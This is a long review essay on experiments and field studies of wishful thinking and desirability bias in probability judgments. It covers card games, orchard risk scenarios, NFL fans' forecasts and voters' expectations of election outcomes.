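Here p(s) is the probability a person would give outcome s if she had no stake in it, f(s) is what she gains from it, ψ is how optimistic she is, and q(s) is the probability she ends up with. Suppose she would gain enough from an event that ψf equals 0.2, and would gain nothing if it didn't happen. The formula multiplies the odds of the event by e^0.2, or about 1.22. A probability of 50 percent becomes 55 percent, but a probability of 2 percent becomes only 2.4 percent. The accuracy bonus is not in the formula, so raising it should not change the bias.

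The gap between Farmers and Bakers was £298 with the £1 bonus, £569 with the £2 bonus and £645 with the £5 bonus. Chance could explain the increase (p = 0.40), but the results were inconsistent with a bias that shrinks in proportion to the bonus (p = 0.014). They don't rule out a smaller reduction. Judging from the standard errors, the true gap could be up to £175 smaller with the £5 bonus than with the £1 bonus.

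The bonus was also a weak incentive to correct a small bias, because the expected penalty under Mayraz's formula grows with the square of the error. Suppose a student's belief about the price has a standard deviation of £2,000 and her hopes shift her forecast by £226, half the gap between Farmers and Bakers. Even with the £5 bonus, this shift would reduce her expected earnings by at most about three pence. The confidence ratings in the shock experiment have the same weakness, since overstating one's confidence by four points costs about three cents on average when the prize is €20.

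In the second experiment, Engelmann and colleagues compared dangerous patterns with safe rounds and estimated that wishful thinking cost participants 87p of an £8 bonus. Yet raising the bonus from 10p to £8 did not significantly reduce the bias, and the margin of error allows a reduction of at most 4 or 5 points out of 17. With the larger bonus, participants took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder, but they became no more accurate, probably because extra effort doesn't help much with a pattern that appears for a fraction of a second.

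The researchers designed the dot task so that effort would help, giving participants up to 40 seconds and letting them count the dots. The larger bonus still didn't significantly reduce bias on average, but it did so among the 154 people who said they had sometimes counted, who also became more accurate. The 214 who said they never counted showed no such improvement, and the 35 who always counted had little bias with either bonus.

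Money may therefore reduce the bias only when it leads people to get better evidence. That would also fit the pooled card and light experiments, where accuracy incentives made no significant difference and participants had nothing more to find out. But participants in the dot task chose whether to count, and the researchers sorted them by what they said afterwards, so people who counted when the bonus was large may have differed from the others in other ways. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning some participants to count.

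### Why a bet is an ambiguous measure of belief

People with the same beliefs can have good reasons to bet differently, so a bet may not show what someone thinks. It still seems to be some evidence, because a person who bets on something she doesn't believe should expect to lose money.

Suppose half the cards in a deck are red, and a player will receive 50 cents if a red card is drawn. She can also bet on either colour at even odds. If she bets 25 cents on black, she gains 25 cents whichever card is drawn. If she bets 25 cents on red, she gains 75 cents from a red card and loses 25 cents on a black one. Both bets gain her 25 cents on average, so her choice reflects her attitude to risk rather than which card she expects. She may also bet on red because betting against the card she wants feels unlucky, or because she enjoys backing it.

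The same problem affects card experiments that reward accuracy, since predicting a card for a 25-cent reward is a small bet. Seybert and Bloomfield's *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets* (2009) therefore distinguishes wishful betting from wishful thinking. Its experiment tested the distinction with 12 decks in which 30, 50 or 70 percent of the cards were red. Players received 50 cents if a card of a particular colour came up, and could bet up to 50 cents on either colour. They also estimated the probability of a red card, but earned nothing for accuracy.

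One group of 22 students was given a range for the share of red cards in each deck, such as 40 to 60 percent. They placed 69 percent of their money on the colour they wanted, although an unbiased player would have divided it evenly. Their stated probabilities showed no bias, so they had favoured that colour without overestimating its chances, unless they hid a bias by reporting the middle of the range.

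### How bets can mislead other people

Seybert and Bloomfield then had three more groups play with the same decks and bonuses. These players were not told the range of red cards and had to work it out from what the first group did.

| What players learned | Players | Money bet on the desired colour | Average error in favour of the desired colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of red cards | 22 | 69% | −0.7 points |
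| First group's average stated probability | 18 | 56.4% | −0.5 points |
| First group's bets and stated probability | 16 | 67.8% | 0.2 points |
| First group's bets only | 18 | 83.5% | 5.5 points |

Players who saw only the first group's bets overestimated the chances of the desired colour by 5.5 percentage points. Seybert and Bloomfield concluded that these players had mistaken wishful bets for evidence about the deck. Players who also saw the first group's stated probabilities avoided the error.

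However, the later players always wanted the same colour as the people whose bets they saw. A count of bets is ambiguous evidence, and the later players' own wishes may have affected how they read it. Giving some of them no stake, or a stake in the other colour, would show how much of the error came from the bets alone.

Seybert and Bloomfield also ran a laboratory market with 32 traders in eight groups of four. Each share was worth 50 laboratory dollars plus two random numbers between −25 and 25. Two traders in each group knew the first number and two knew the second, so each pair could learn about the number they were missing by watching the other pair trade. Before trading began, all four received a stake in the same direction. In some rounds they would gain if the share's value was high, and in others they would gain if it was low.

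Relative to the share's true value, the closing price averaged $4.20 higher when the traders wanted a high value than when they wanted a low one. The traders' own estimates of the value, given after trading, were $3.63 higher. Traders in the same group also had biases of similar size, as one would expect if they influenced each other.

This similarity makes the market result less certain than it looks. Seybert and Bloomfield report a p-value of 0.0001 for the effect on estimates, but that calculation treats 32 traders as independent observations. Treating each group as one observation gives a p-value of about 0.10. Two groups produced most of the effect, with gaps of $8.66 and $13.91, while the other six averaged about $1.

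Wishful bets are less likely to distort a real market when traders want different outcomes. Seybert and Bloomfield cite a market on the 1988 US presidential election, where supporters of George Bush and Michael Dukakis tended to buy shares in their own candidate. The two groups' bets largely offset each other, and less partisan traders set the price. Bets are less likely to offset each other when employees trade on their company's future sales, since most of them will want sales to be high.

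### Good and bad financial news

Another group of experiments tests whether people learn more from good news than from bad. Suppose a woman has a 50 percent chance of winning a prize and receives a clue that is right two times out of three. By Bayes' theorem, her chance is now 67 percent if the clue is favourable and 33 percent if it is unfavourable. If she raises her estimate to 67 percent after good news but lowers it only to 40 percent after bad news, she gives too little weight to the bad news.

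Barron (2021), in *Belief updating*, tested whether people favour good news when only money is at stake. Participants learned the starting probabilities of two possible states, then received a series of imperfect clues and stated a new probability after each one. In some tasks the two states paid the same, and in others one paid more. Barron found no sign that people favoured good news. Their answers were, on average, close to those given by Bayes' theorem. Individuals varied a great deal, but Barron found no sizeable group who treated good and bad news differently. *Desirability and information processing* (2017) also reports no support for the idea that people favour good news about a desirable event unrelated to their self-image.

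Coutts (2017), in *Good News and Bad News are Still News*, found that people gave more weight to bad news than to good news. The same pattern appeared when the news was neither good nor bad, so desire could not have caused it. In the published version, Coutts (2019) warned against assuming that unequal responses to news come from psychological motives. Engelmann and colleagues cite work by Coutts that found wishful thinking in one of three tasks, where higher pay for accuracy did not reduce it.

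People can respond equally to good and bad news and still have a desirability bias. In Mayraz's formula, desire multiplies the odds of a welcome outcome by a fixed amount, and new evidence changes those odds as Bayes' theorem requires. A person who gave all the news its proper weight would therefore overestimate the probability of that outcome throughout. Barron's participants also stayed close to the correct probabilities on average, which suggests that any such bias was small in that task. But they started from a probability that the experimenter gave them, whereas Mayraz's students had to form their own expectation from a chart.

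### Which differences could explain the conflicting results

The best-supported difference is ambiguity. Engelmann and colleagues varied it within each of their first four experiments, and the bias grew with it every time. Part of this increase could be arithmetic, because even a slight preference for one answer will reverse more choices when the evidence is nearly balanced. That explanation does not apply to Mayraz's forecasts, which could take any value in the price range, and the bias was also larger there when people were less certain. But Mayraz sorted the charts by how confident students had been instead of varying the uncertainty independently, so the charts may have differed in other ways.

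The evidence for fear of loss is weaker. Engelmann and colleagues' fifth experiment compared losses with gains directly and found opposite biases, but it used only one kind of task. The card experiments show that gains can bias predictions too.

In some tasks, the amount of bias depends on the form of the answer. Park and colleagues randomly varied whether people predicted the outcome of a contest or judged its likelihood, and found more bias in the predictions. Seybert and Bloomfield's first group showed bias in their bets but not in their probabilities. But the shock experiment found about as much bias in probabilities derived from confidence ratings as in choices. Asking for a probability may protect against the bias mainly when people have a number to copy, as Seybert and Bloomfield's players did and people looking at a tilted pattern did not.

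None of these experiments tested that idea properly. Seybert and Bloomfield came closest by collecting both bets and probabilities from people with clear evidence and people with ambiguous evidence. But the ambiguous evidence was other people's wishful bets, which already favoured the desired colour. A better test would use neutral evidence, vary its clarity, and randomly ask some people for a choice and others for a probability. Including both gains and losses would show whether fear matters in all these conditions or only when people identify ambiguous images.

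## Experiments in which bad outcomes are judged more likely

In some of the experiments that Harris and colleagues published in 2017, people gave a bad outcome a higher probability than a neutral one. A desirability bias should have lowered those estimates. But people with a stake in an outcome, besides wanting or fearing it, also have a reason to think about it and to worry about being caught unprepared, which could make even a bad outcome seem more likely.

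### Excitement mistaken for likelihood

Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, argued that any stake in an outcome, good or bad, makes it seem more likely. In his view, a stake makes people excited or tense, and they misread this arousal as a sign that the outcome is likely. A football fan's pulse might quicken whether she pictures her team winning or losing, making the result she pictures seem more likely. She might therefore give her team a 55 percent chance of winning a cup final when asked about winning, and a 55 percent chance of losing it when asked about losing.

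Vosgerau reported four studies. In the first, arousal increased people's likelihood judgments. Based on the second, Vosgerau attributed the increase to people misreading the arousal they felt from having a stake in the outcome. In the third, people made the same mistake for both desirable and undesirable events. In the fourth, football fans showed both optimism and pessimism. Vosgerau concluded that people's probability estimates might be too pessimistic as often as too optimistic.

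If he was right, many earlier experiments could not have detected the effect, because they compared gains with losses. Suppose people would put the chance of drawing a marked card at 40 percent if the card were worth nothing, and at 45 percent whether it won them a dollar or lost them one. An experimenter who compared only the gain with the loss would find no difference and conclude that stakes don't matter.

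One early experiment does not fit this account. In Pruitt and Hoge's study of flashing lights, the value of a flash ranged from a loss of 50 cents to a gain of 50 cents, and the probabilities participants gave rose steadily with that value. If any stake made a flash seem more likely, the probabilities should have been lowest for values near zero. Harris's doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (2009), gives a reason to doubt this result too. Participants may have assumed that an experimenter would not take their money, and so had grounds to think a flash that lost them money was less likely.

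De Molière and Harris (2016), in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, tested Vosgerau's claim by repeating his procedures and by using new ones. They could not reproduce his results, and a Bayesian meta-analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. This is stronger evidence against his account than a single non-significant result, which might only mean that a study was too small.

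The idea that people mistake arousal for likelihood therefore has little support. The failed replications do not rule out other ways that having a stake in an outcome could raise estimates of its likelihood. Even the mixture of optimism and pessimism among football fans could have another cause, since asking about an outcome, whether a win or a loss, draws attention to it.

### Deadly apples and sour apples

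A severity effect occurs when people judge a bad outcome more likely because it is worse. The effect is hard to study in real events because the worst ones are often rare, and people tend to overestimate the frequency of rare events. Harris gives the example of medical specialists who overestimated the probability that a growth on a scan was a malignant tumour. They may have done so because cancer is terrible, or just because malignant tumours were uncommon.

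Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, avoided this problem with an invented orchard. Participants saw a grid of 2,236 squares, each representing an apple tree, with grey for trees with good apples and yellow for trees with bad ones. Some read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous, while others read that they were sour. Everyone estimated the chance that the farmer's daughter would pick a bad apple if she chose a tree at random. They did this for three grids, in which less than 5 percent, half, or more than 90 percent of the squares were yellow.

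Participants gave higher estimates when the apples were deadly, but not because they looked more carefully when a life was at stake. For the grid with the fewest yellow squares, people who read about sour apples already overestimated the risk at 13 percent, and people who read about deadly apples overestimated it even more.

Two further experiments, one with new colours and more closely matched stories, gave the same result. But Harris's thesis also describes two experiments that did not appear in the published article, which used a different story and found no effect. Participants read about a bomber that was short of fuel and had to drop its bomb. They looked at a map and estimated the chance that the bomb would miss a river and explode on land, which was a crowded city in one version and empty fields in the other.

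The differences in the table are approximate values that follow from the test statistics in the thesis.

| Experiment | Participants analysed | Difference between severe and mild versions |
|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 73 | 5 points |
| Orchard, repeated | 100 | 3 points |
| Orchard, new colours and wording | 227 | 3 points |
| Bomber | 61 | Not significant |
| Bomber, with a grid over the map | 110 | Not significant |

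The bomber experiments do not rule out an effect of severity on the estimates. The margin of error was about 5 points in the first and more than 3 in the second, so an effect as large as the one in the later orchard experiments could have gone undetected.

### Whether anyone can prevent the harm

Harris and his colleagues suspected that control explained the difference between the two stories. A warning could save the farmer's daughter, because he might still keep her out of the orchard, but nobody could do anything about the bomb.

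They tested this with two versions of the deadly orchard story. In one, the farmer asked the participant for an estimate to help him decide whether to put up an electric fence, which carried a small risk of hurting his daughter. In the other, he had tried everything and could not keep her out. The 192 participants gave estimates about 3 points higher on average when the farmer could still act, although the apples were equally deadly in both versions.

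A final experiment varied both severity and control. Its 205 participants estimated the chance that debris from Royal Air Force (RAF) training flights would fall on land rather than in a river. The land was either a crowded town or wasteland. In one version, the RAF was still considering the site and asked for the estimate; in the other, it had no alternative site. Estimates were roughly 4 points higher for the town than for the wasteland when the RAF could still choose, and roughly 1 point higher when it could not. These figures are again reconstructed from test statistics, and one statistic in the thesis seems to be a misprint because it does not match the significance level printed beside it.

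The difference between the two gaps was not significant, as in Windschitl and colleagues' trivia experiments. Harris also ran a test tailored to his prediction that the estimates would be highest when the outcome was both severe and controllable, and that test was significant. But it could have been significant even if severity and control had each raised the estimates separately, so the experiment supports the role of control only weakly.

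Players in the later counter game could not influence which counter they drew, so control also cannot explain why people gave higher estimates when the red counter would cost someone £5. That result did not recur overall in the follow-up study and may have been due to chance. If it was real, something besides the usefulness of a warning must have raised the estimates.

### When an underestimate costs more than an overestimate

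Harris explains the role of control with an asymmetric loss function, which means that errors in one direction do more harm than equal errors in the other. If the farmer underestimates the danger of the orchard, he may leave the gate open and lose his daughter, whereas if he overestimates it, he may build a fence he doesn't need.

Suppose the farmer thinks the share of poisoned trees is equally likely to be any figure from 10 to 30 percent. The median is 20 percent, so the true share is equally likely to be above or below that. Suppose he also loses 4 units for each percentage point by which he underestimates the share and 1 unit for each point by which he overestimates it.

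If he reports 20 percent, raising the figure by a point would reduce his loss by about 4 units half the time and increase it by about 1 unit the other half, so he should raise it. He should stop at 26 percent, where there is a 20 percent chance that the true share is higher and an 80 percent chance that it is lower. There, the expected reduction from adding another point (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 units) equals the expected increase (0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units). Exaggerating from 20 to 26 percent lowers his expected loss from 12.5 units to 8, but going on to 30 percent raises it to 10.

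The report with the smallest expected loss is always at the same percentile of a person's uncertainty:

percentile = u / (u + o)

Here u is the loss from each point of underestimation and o is the loss from each point of overestimation. When u is 4 and o is 1, the answer is the 80th percentile. When u and o are equal, it is the median. When o is four times u, it is the 20th percentile, which would be 14 percent for the farmer.

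The size of the shift also depends on how uncertain he is. If he had counted most of the trees and knew that the share was between 19 and 21 percent, the same consequences of error would raise his report by only 0.6 percentage points. If nobody could act on the estimate, an error in either direction would do no harm, so he would have no reason to shift it. This is why Harris expected severity to matter in the orchard and not in the bomber story.

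Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, used asymmetric losses to explain how people interpret a doctor's words. People who considered skin cancer and stomach trouble equally common took "a slight chance" of skin cancer to mean a higher number than "a slight chance" of stomach trouble. Weber argued that underestimating the risk of cancer could lead a patient to skip check-ups that would save her life, while overestimating it would lead to a few unnecessary ones. But the patient may also suspect that a doctor uses gentler words when the news is worse, which would give her a good reason to think the risk is higher than the phrase usually means.

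Weber argued that underestimating the chance of a good outcome is also usually worse than overestimating it, because confidence can help bring about success. Harris replied that a good outcome either happens or does not, so there is no loss to guard against. That reply is too strict, because a researcher who underestimates her chance of winning a grant may never apply, and missing out on the grant could hurt her far more than wasting a week on an application.

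In Harris's own experiments, making a good outcome better did not change how likely people judged it to be. In one, participants estimated the chance that an employee would pick a box with a prize in it, and they gave similar estimates whether the prize was a £9,820 diamond watch or a £9.99 paperweight. The employee had no decision to make that depended on the estimate, so this result doesn't settle the disagreement with Weber. It does count against Vosgerau's claim that a bigger stake makes any outcome seem more likely, although few participants are likely to have been very excited about a prize for an imaginary employee.

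### Changed beliefs and cautious reports

A farmer who says 26 percent may have come to believe that 26 percent is the most likely figure. Or he may still think 20 percent is the best guess and add 6 points for safety. In the second case he has no false belief, but a listener who takes his answer as his best guess will be misled.

The difference matters to anyone who uses the estimate. Suppose the farmer's wife weighs the price of the fence against the danger to their daughter and decides the fence is worth building if more than 25 percent of the trees are poisoned. If the farmer's best guess is 20 percent, she should not build it. But if he raises his estimate to 26 percent because of the danger, she will build it, even though her threshold already accounts for that danger.

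Harris thinks that people's beliefs probably change, but his evidence is indirect. Participants who wrote to him afterwards asked only how accurate they had been, which suggests that they had not exaggerated on purpose. He also cites a 1999 experiment by Bottom and Paese, in which pairs of participants negotiated the price of a used truck. Buyers estimated the lowest price the seller would accept, and sellers estimated the highest price the buyer would pay. Both groups were too hopeful. The other side never saw these estimates, so exaggerating them would not have helped in the negotiation. When the two sides revealed their real limits at the end, some participants kept to their own estimates and concluded that their opponents were lying.

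The bargaining experiment shows that asymmetric losses can produce optimism. A buyer who underestimates the lowest price the seller will accept can make a low offer and raise it later, while one who overestimates it may pay too much and never find out. But the buyers also wanted that price to be low, so ordinary wishful thinking could have produced the same estimates.

In another example, Weber describes someone who has heard two estimates of a used car's value, $2,300 from a mechanic and $1,800 from an uncle. Weighted by how much she trusts each source, they average $2,150. In a model that the psychologists Michael Birnbaum and Steven Stegner developed in 1979, a buyer's agent gives extra weight to the lower estimate and a seller's agent to the higher one. With Weber's weights, the buyer's agent would put the car's true value at $2,025 and the seller's agent would put it at $2,275. Birnbaum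 and Stegner found this pattern in people's judgments, but the pattern doesn't show whether the agents believed their figures or were being careful on behalf of their clients.

The orchard experiments cannot separate belief from caution either, since participants gave only one number and nothing they did afterwards depended on what they believed. Researchers could ask for both a best guess and a figure to give the farmer, and pay participants for the accuracy of the best guess. If the deadly apples raised only the figure for the farmer, people were being cautious, but if the best guess rose too, their beliefs had probably changed. People might still add a safety margin to their best guess out of habit, so the payment would have to be large enough to make them think carefully.

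### Imagining losses and thinking about one's own side

In five experiments reported in *Losses loom more likely than gains*, Bilgin (2012) found that people tended to judge losses more likely than gains. Bilgin's explanation, which does not depend on the consequences of errors, is that losses attract attention, so people imagine them more readily, and imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely.

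This could affect decisions. Suppose someone can toss a coin to win or lose £100. If she thinks the loss is 55 percent likely, she expects to lose £10 on average (0.45 × £100 − 0.55 × £100 = −£10), and she will turn the bet down even if losing £100 would hurt no more than winning £100 would please her. In *Losses loom more likely than gains*, imagination affected how willing people expected to be to take an even gamble, and their sense of the probabilities statistically accounted for this effect. But people who dislike a bet for other reasons may also convince themselves that they will lose it, and this kind of statistical link cannot easily rule that out.

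Vivid imagination could explain why participants judged deadly apples more likely than sour ones. It less easily explains why their estimates depended on whether the farmer could act, since the daughter might die in both versions. However, participants who had to advise him about a fence may have pictured her death more vividly than those who only had to estimate a proportion.

Attention can also produce errors in both directions even when what people want stays the same. In Krizan and Windschitl's trivia contests, participants always gained if their teammate won, yet they were too optimistic about easy categories and too pessimistic about hard ones. Wishful thinking alone should have made them too optimistic about both.

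Suppose a participant expects both her teammate and the opponent to answer eight out of ten questions correctly about fast food, and two out of ten about baroque music. The two players are evenly matched in both categories, so the teammate's chance of winning should be 50 percent each time. But the participant thinks less about the opponent. Starting from 50 percent, she adds 5 points for each correct answer above five that she expects from her teammate and subtracts only 2.5 for each one she expects from the opponent, and she does the reverse for scores below five. Her estimate is 57.5 percent for fast food (50 + 15 − 7.5) and 42.5 percent for baroque music (50 − 15 + 7.5). The two errors cancel, so on average she looks unbiased.

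Researchers could test this explanation by asking participants about the opponent's chances. If participants then thought mostly about the opponent, they should overrate those chances in easy categories and underrate them in hard ones, even though they would still want their teammate to win.

### Predicting the direction of the error

We therefore can't tell whether someone's estimate is too high or too low just from knowing that she has a stake in the outcome. A woman who owns a house by a river doesn't want it to flood, and that wish could lower her estimate of the risk. If she is deciding whether to buy sandbags, she might give a higher estimate because she could lose the house by underestimating the risk. If she is selling the house, she has a reason to quote a low figure whatever she believes. To predict the direction of her error, we would need to know at least what she will use the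 estimate for and who will hear it.

People who fear an outcome do not always judge it more likely. In an experiment by Engelmann and colleagues, participants who could not prevent an electric shock tended to see the pattern that meant they were safe. How soon people expect to learn the outcome may also matter. In a 1998 experiment by Taylor and Shepperd, which Harris discusses, people believed they were being tested for a medical condition. Those who thought the condition was serious lost their optimism when they expected the result very soon. Among people who did not expect a result, the seriousness of the condition made no difference.

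## Studies of sports fans and voters

Most experiments on desirability bias use small stakes, such as a dollar or a candy bar. Lifelong football fans care far more about whether their team wins, and they have had years to learn how often it loses. Studies of fans and voters can therefore show whether strong desires affect forecasts and whether experience removes the bias. But researchers can't randomly assign people a team or a party, so people on opposite sides may differ in what they know as well as in what they want.

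### A season of football predictions

Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, asked American football fans to forecast National Football League (NFL) games each week of the 2008 season. They analysed the answers of 386 fans who completed at least 14 of the 17 weekly surveys. Fans predicted the winner and the point difference for each game, but did not state probabilities. They could earn up to $3.50 a week, minus 25 cents for each point of average error in their predicted margins. The most accurate fan each week also won a $50 gift card.

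Fans picked their favourite team to win 69 percent of the time, although these teams won only half their games. The bias weakened a little early in the season but then grew again, and was as strong after four months as after four weeks.

As the season went on, the fans got better at telling which games their favourite team would win, but they still expected it to win too many. A weather forecaster can likewise tell warm days from cold ones and still predict temperatures that are ten degrees too high on average. The fans improved only in their picks, not in their predicted margins.

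One season also gives a fan less feedback than it seems to. Suppose she thinks her team has a 60 percent chance in each of its 16 games, when the true chance is 50 percent. She expects 9.6 wins and the team wins 8 on average, but the standard deviation from luck is two wins, so the season gives her little reason to think she was wrong. Over ten seasons, she would expect 16 wins too many, and the standard deviation would be only about six. A fan who kept a tally for that long should notice the error, but few fans are likely to keep one.

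### Isolating desire without random assignment

A fan may pick her favourite team to win because it is good, or because she knows more about it than about its opponents. Massey and colleagues adjusted for both possibilities. They measured quality by each team's record, its chance of reaching the championship game (inferred from ticket prices) and the point spread (the winning margin bookmakers expect). They measured familiarity by how much each fan claimed to know about the team and how much of its games she had watched. Before most of these adjustments, fans were 18.8 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was their favourite. Afterwards, the difference was 16.4 points, so team quality and familiarity, as measured, explained little of the bias.

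If desire causes the bias, stronger desires should produce more of it. Before the season, the fans had rated how much they liked every team, and they were more likely to pick the teams they liked more. Half the fans also rated each week how much they wanted their favourite team to win its next game. A rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a 5-percentage-point higher chance of picking the team.

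The weekly ratings are useful because a fan's history with her team stays the same while the importance of a win changes. But fans gave these ratings after making their predictions, and someone who has just picked her team in a paid contest has an extra reason to want it to win. Massey and colleagues adjusted for the team but apparently not for the individual fan, so the result may partly reflect differences between keen and less keen fans.

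The bias was largest in games that bookmakers expected to be close. Massey and colleagues found this pattern in the predicted margins as well as the picks. The margins are better evidence that people follow their wishes most when the outcome is uncertain, because a fixed bias of a few points toward a preferred team would reverse more picks in close games but shift the predicted margin equally in every game.

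Adjusting for how much fans know doesn't account for differences in which facts they know. Equally attentive fans in Chicago and Green Bay may each have heard all summer how well the local quarterback is training, and could overrate the local team for that reason rather than because they want it to win.

Massey and colleagues also described the size of the effect misleadingly. The share of fans who picked the team they wanted to win rose to about 70 percent, but the paper said that for these fans a 50 percent chance became a 70 percent chance. Suppose fans' estimates of their team's chances in an even game average 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each fan picks the team she thinks more likely to win. Raising every estimate by about 5 points would then raise the share of picks from 50 to 70 percent.

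### Fifty dollars for the right answer

The fans may not have believed their picks. The payments gave them little reason to set loyalty aside when predicting, since overstating one team's margin by six points would cost a fan at most about 10 cents in a typical week.

Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, tested whether fans would still pick their own team when a wrong prediction meant missing out on more money. They asked 770 NFL fans to predict the winner of one game and promised them a gift certificate for a correct answer, worth $5 for some and $50 for others. About half were "partisans", who predicted a game involving their favourite team, and the rest were "neutrals", who predicted a game involving neither their favourite nor their least favourite team. With the $50 prize, a partisan who privately gave her team a 40 percent chance would expect to win $10 less on average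 by picking it than by picking its opponent.

Partisans picked their own team 81.0 percent of the time when $5 was at stake and 75.7 percent when $50 was. The difference was not statistically significant. Some of these picks were reasonable, because slightly more than half the partisans supported the team that bookmakers favoured. Simmons and Massey therefore compared partisans with neutrals and controlled for which team was stronger. The odds of picking a team were 4.8 times as high among its own fans as among neutrals, and about 4.1 times as high when $50 was at stake.

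The larger prize may have reduced the bias somewhat. The published estimates imply an odds ratio of about 5.6 with the $5 prize, and the margin of error is wide enough that the $50 prize could have more than halved it. But fans offered $50 still showed a clear bias.

Simmons and Massey also asked fans whether they believed their predictions. They counted a fan as a "true believer" only if she gave her predicted winner more than a 50 percent chance, said she would be more surprised if it lost, claimed the highest possible motivation to be accurate, and said she genuinely believed it would win. Among the 313 fans (41 percent) who met all four conditions, the odds ratio between partisans and neutrals fell to 3.3 but remained highly significant.

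These answers suggest that the bias affected some fans' stated probabilities as well as their picks. But fans answered after making a prediction they could not change, so some may have adjusted their answers to fit it. Simmons and Massey also asked fans only for the probability that their predicted winner would win. Because partisans and neutrals often picked different teams, the averages don't show how much higher partisans rated the same team's chances.

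As with the bets on cards, offering a bonus for accuracy can't establish whether people believe their predictions. *Betting Your Favorite to Win* (Morewedge, Tang and Larrick, 2018) found that people were reluctant to bet against their preferred teams and presidential candidates, even though such a bet would partly compensate them for a defeat. It concluded that optimism did not explain this reluctance and that people were protecting their identity as supporters. If so, some fans will give up money to remain loyal. Others may hedge by predicting a defeat, which would make them look less biased than they are.

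Massey and colleagues had suggested that laboratory experiments found weak effects because their stakes were too small, but comparing the odds ratios casts some doubt on this. An odds ratio of 4.8 between fans and neutrals implies one of about 23 (4.8 squared) between fans of opposing teams. In the obstacle race that Park and colleagues showed to students, the odds ratio for predictions was about 22, although the students had been supporting their runner for only a few minutes. The two events were too different for a precise comparison, but small stakes can evidently produce a large bias in predictions when people have to interpret the evidence. The odds ratio in games of chance was much smaller, at 2.26, but this may be more because the cards left little to interpret than because only a dollar was at stake.

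### Fans' numerical estimates

Love, Kopeć and Guest (2015), in *Optimism Bias in Fans and Sports Reporters*, asked 1,116 NFL fans how many games their favourite and least favourite teams would win in the next season. Teams played 16 games a season at the time, so the average across all teams had to be 8 wins, apart from rare ties. Fans predicted 9.6 wins for teams they liked and 6.1 for teams they disliked. If these totals reflect what fans expected from each game, they gave the teams average chances of winning of about 60 and 38 percent.

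The researchers gave every team equal weight, so the popularity of successful teams can't explain these averages. Salience alone, which was one explanation for the World Cup results, can't explain them either, because the question also drew attention to the disliked team and fans still underrated it. But fans may have heard mostly good things about the team they liked and mostly bad things about the one they disliked, and Love and colleagues did not reward accuracy.

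In another field study, Donkor and several colleagues had about 2,400 people in Kenya and the United Kingdom place nearly 40,000 bets on English football matches. *What soccer fans can teach us about rationale and distortion*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that fans rated their own team's chance of winning 10 to 18 percent higher and bet 20 percent more on it. If those are relative increases, fans would give their own team about a 55 to 59 percent chance when its real chance was even. That bias is smaller than the NFL fans' picks might suggest.

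### How likely voters think their candidate is to win

Most surveys of voters since Hayes's 1932 figures have asked only who will win. Delavande and Manski (2011), in *Candidate Preferences and Expectations of Election Outcomes*, asked members of an American internet panel for the probability that they would vote for each candidate and the probability that each candidate would win. The table shows average answers from mid-September 2008, when Barack Obama ran against John McCain, and mid-September 2010, when the survey covered 12 of the states electing governors.

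| Respondent's own chance of voting Democratic | Obama's chance of winning in 2008 | Democrat's chance of winning governor's race in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 32% |
| 25% | 43% | 37% |
| 50% | 51% | 48% |
| 75% | 61% | 59% |
| 100% | 65% | 63% |

Committed supporters of opposing candidates differed by 25 to 31 points in their estimates of a candidate's chances, even though they could all see the same polls. Their estimates did not converge as more polls came out. By the end of October 2008, when the polls had moved towards Obama, the median estimate of his chances had risen from 60 to 80 percent among his committed supporters, but only from 45 to 50 percent among people who were certain not to vote for him.

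Education seems to reduce the gap. Delavande and Manski emphasised that the gap appeared in every group, but their 2008 estimates imply that it was about 37 points among people with at most 12 years of schooling and about 18 points among those with 16 or more. In *Citizen Forecasts of the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election*, Miller, Wang and colleagues also found that education and skill with numbers reduced partisan bias. More than 19,000 people in their survey gave probabilities for individual states.

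These gaps are much larger than most effects on stated probabilities in controlled experiments, but desire may account for only part of them. Delavande and Manski relate them to the false consensus effect, people's tendency to assume that others share their preferences. A voter who finds Obama convincing may expect other voters to find him convincing too, whether or not she hopes they will.

Delavande and Manski also interviewed the same people repeatedly. When someone's chance of voting Democratic rose by 10 points, their estimate of the Democrat's chance of winning typically rose by 2 or 3 points. Lasting differences between voters can't explain changes within one person, but a good debate performance by the Democrat could raise both numbers at once.

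In *Wishful Thinking in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election*, Krizan, Miller and Johar (2010) surveyed uncommitted young voters four times in the month before the election. Preferences predicted later expectations, but expectations did not predict later preferences, which counts against the bandwagon effect as an explanation for the link between them. The link remained after the researchers accounted for how popular each voter thought the candidates were, so false consensus probably doesn't explain all of it. Timing is still weaker evidence of causation than random assignment, since a voter who has begun to like a candidate may start hearing more from that candidate's supporters.

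### Welcome and unwelcome polls

Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, gave voters new evidence and measured how much their expectations changed. Before the 2016 US presidential election, they asked 900 people whom they wanted to win and whom they expected to win. Participants answered the second question by moving a slider between Hillary Clinton's name and Donald Trump's. The slider recorded a number from 0 to 100 but did not display it, so participants indicated their confidence without stating a probability. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to read about polls that suggested either a Clinton win or a Trump win, and participants used the slider again.

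Welcome evidence usually also confirms what people already believe, so it is hard to tell whether they accept it because they like it or because they expected it. But in 2016 many Trump supporters thought Clinton would win, so polls favouring Trump were welcome to them even though they contradicted what they believed.

The 811 participants in the final analysis moved further towards the evidence when it favoured the candidate they wanted. They also moved further when it contradicted their expectations than when it confirmed them, probably because many had started near one end of the slider and had little room to become more confident. After excluding people who had started out confident, Tappin and colleagues found a median shift of 3.1 points towards welcome evidence and 0.7 points towards unwelcome evidence.

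The researchers randomly assigned which evidence people read, but not which candidate they wanted to win. A Trump supporter and a Clinton supporter might both expect Clinton to win and then read that Trump is ahead. If the Trump supporter revises his forecast more, the reason may be that he wants Trump to win. But he may also have read that pollsters were missing Trump voters, which would give him grounds to take a Trump lead seriously and to discount a Clinton lead.

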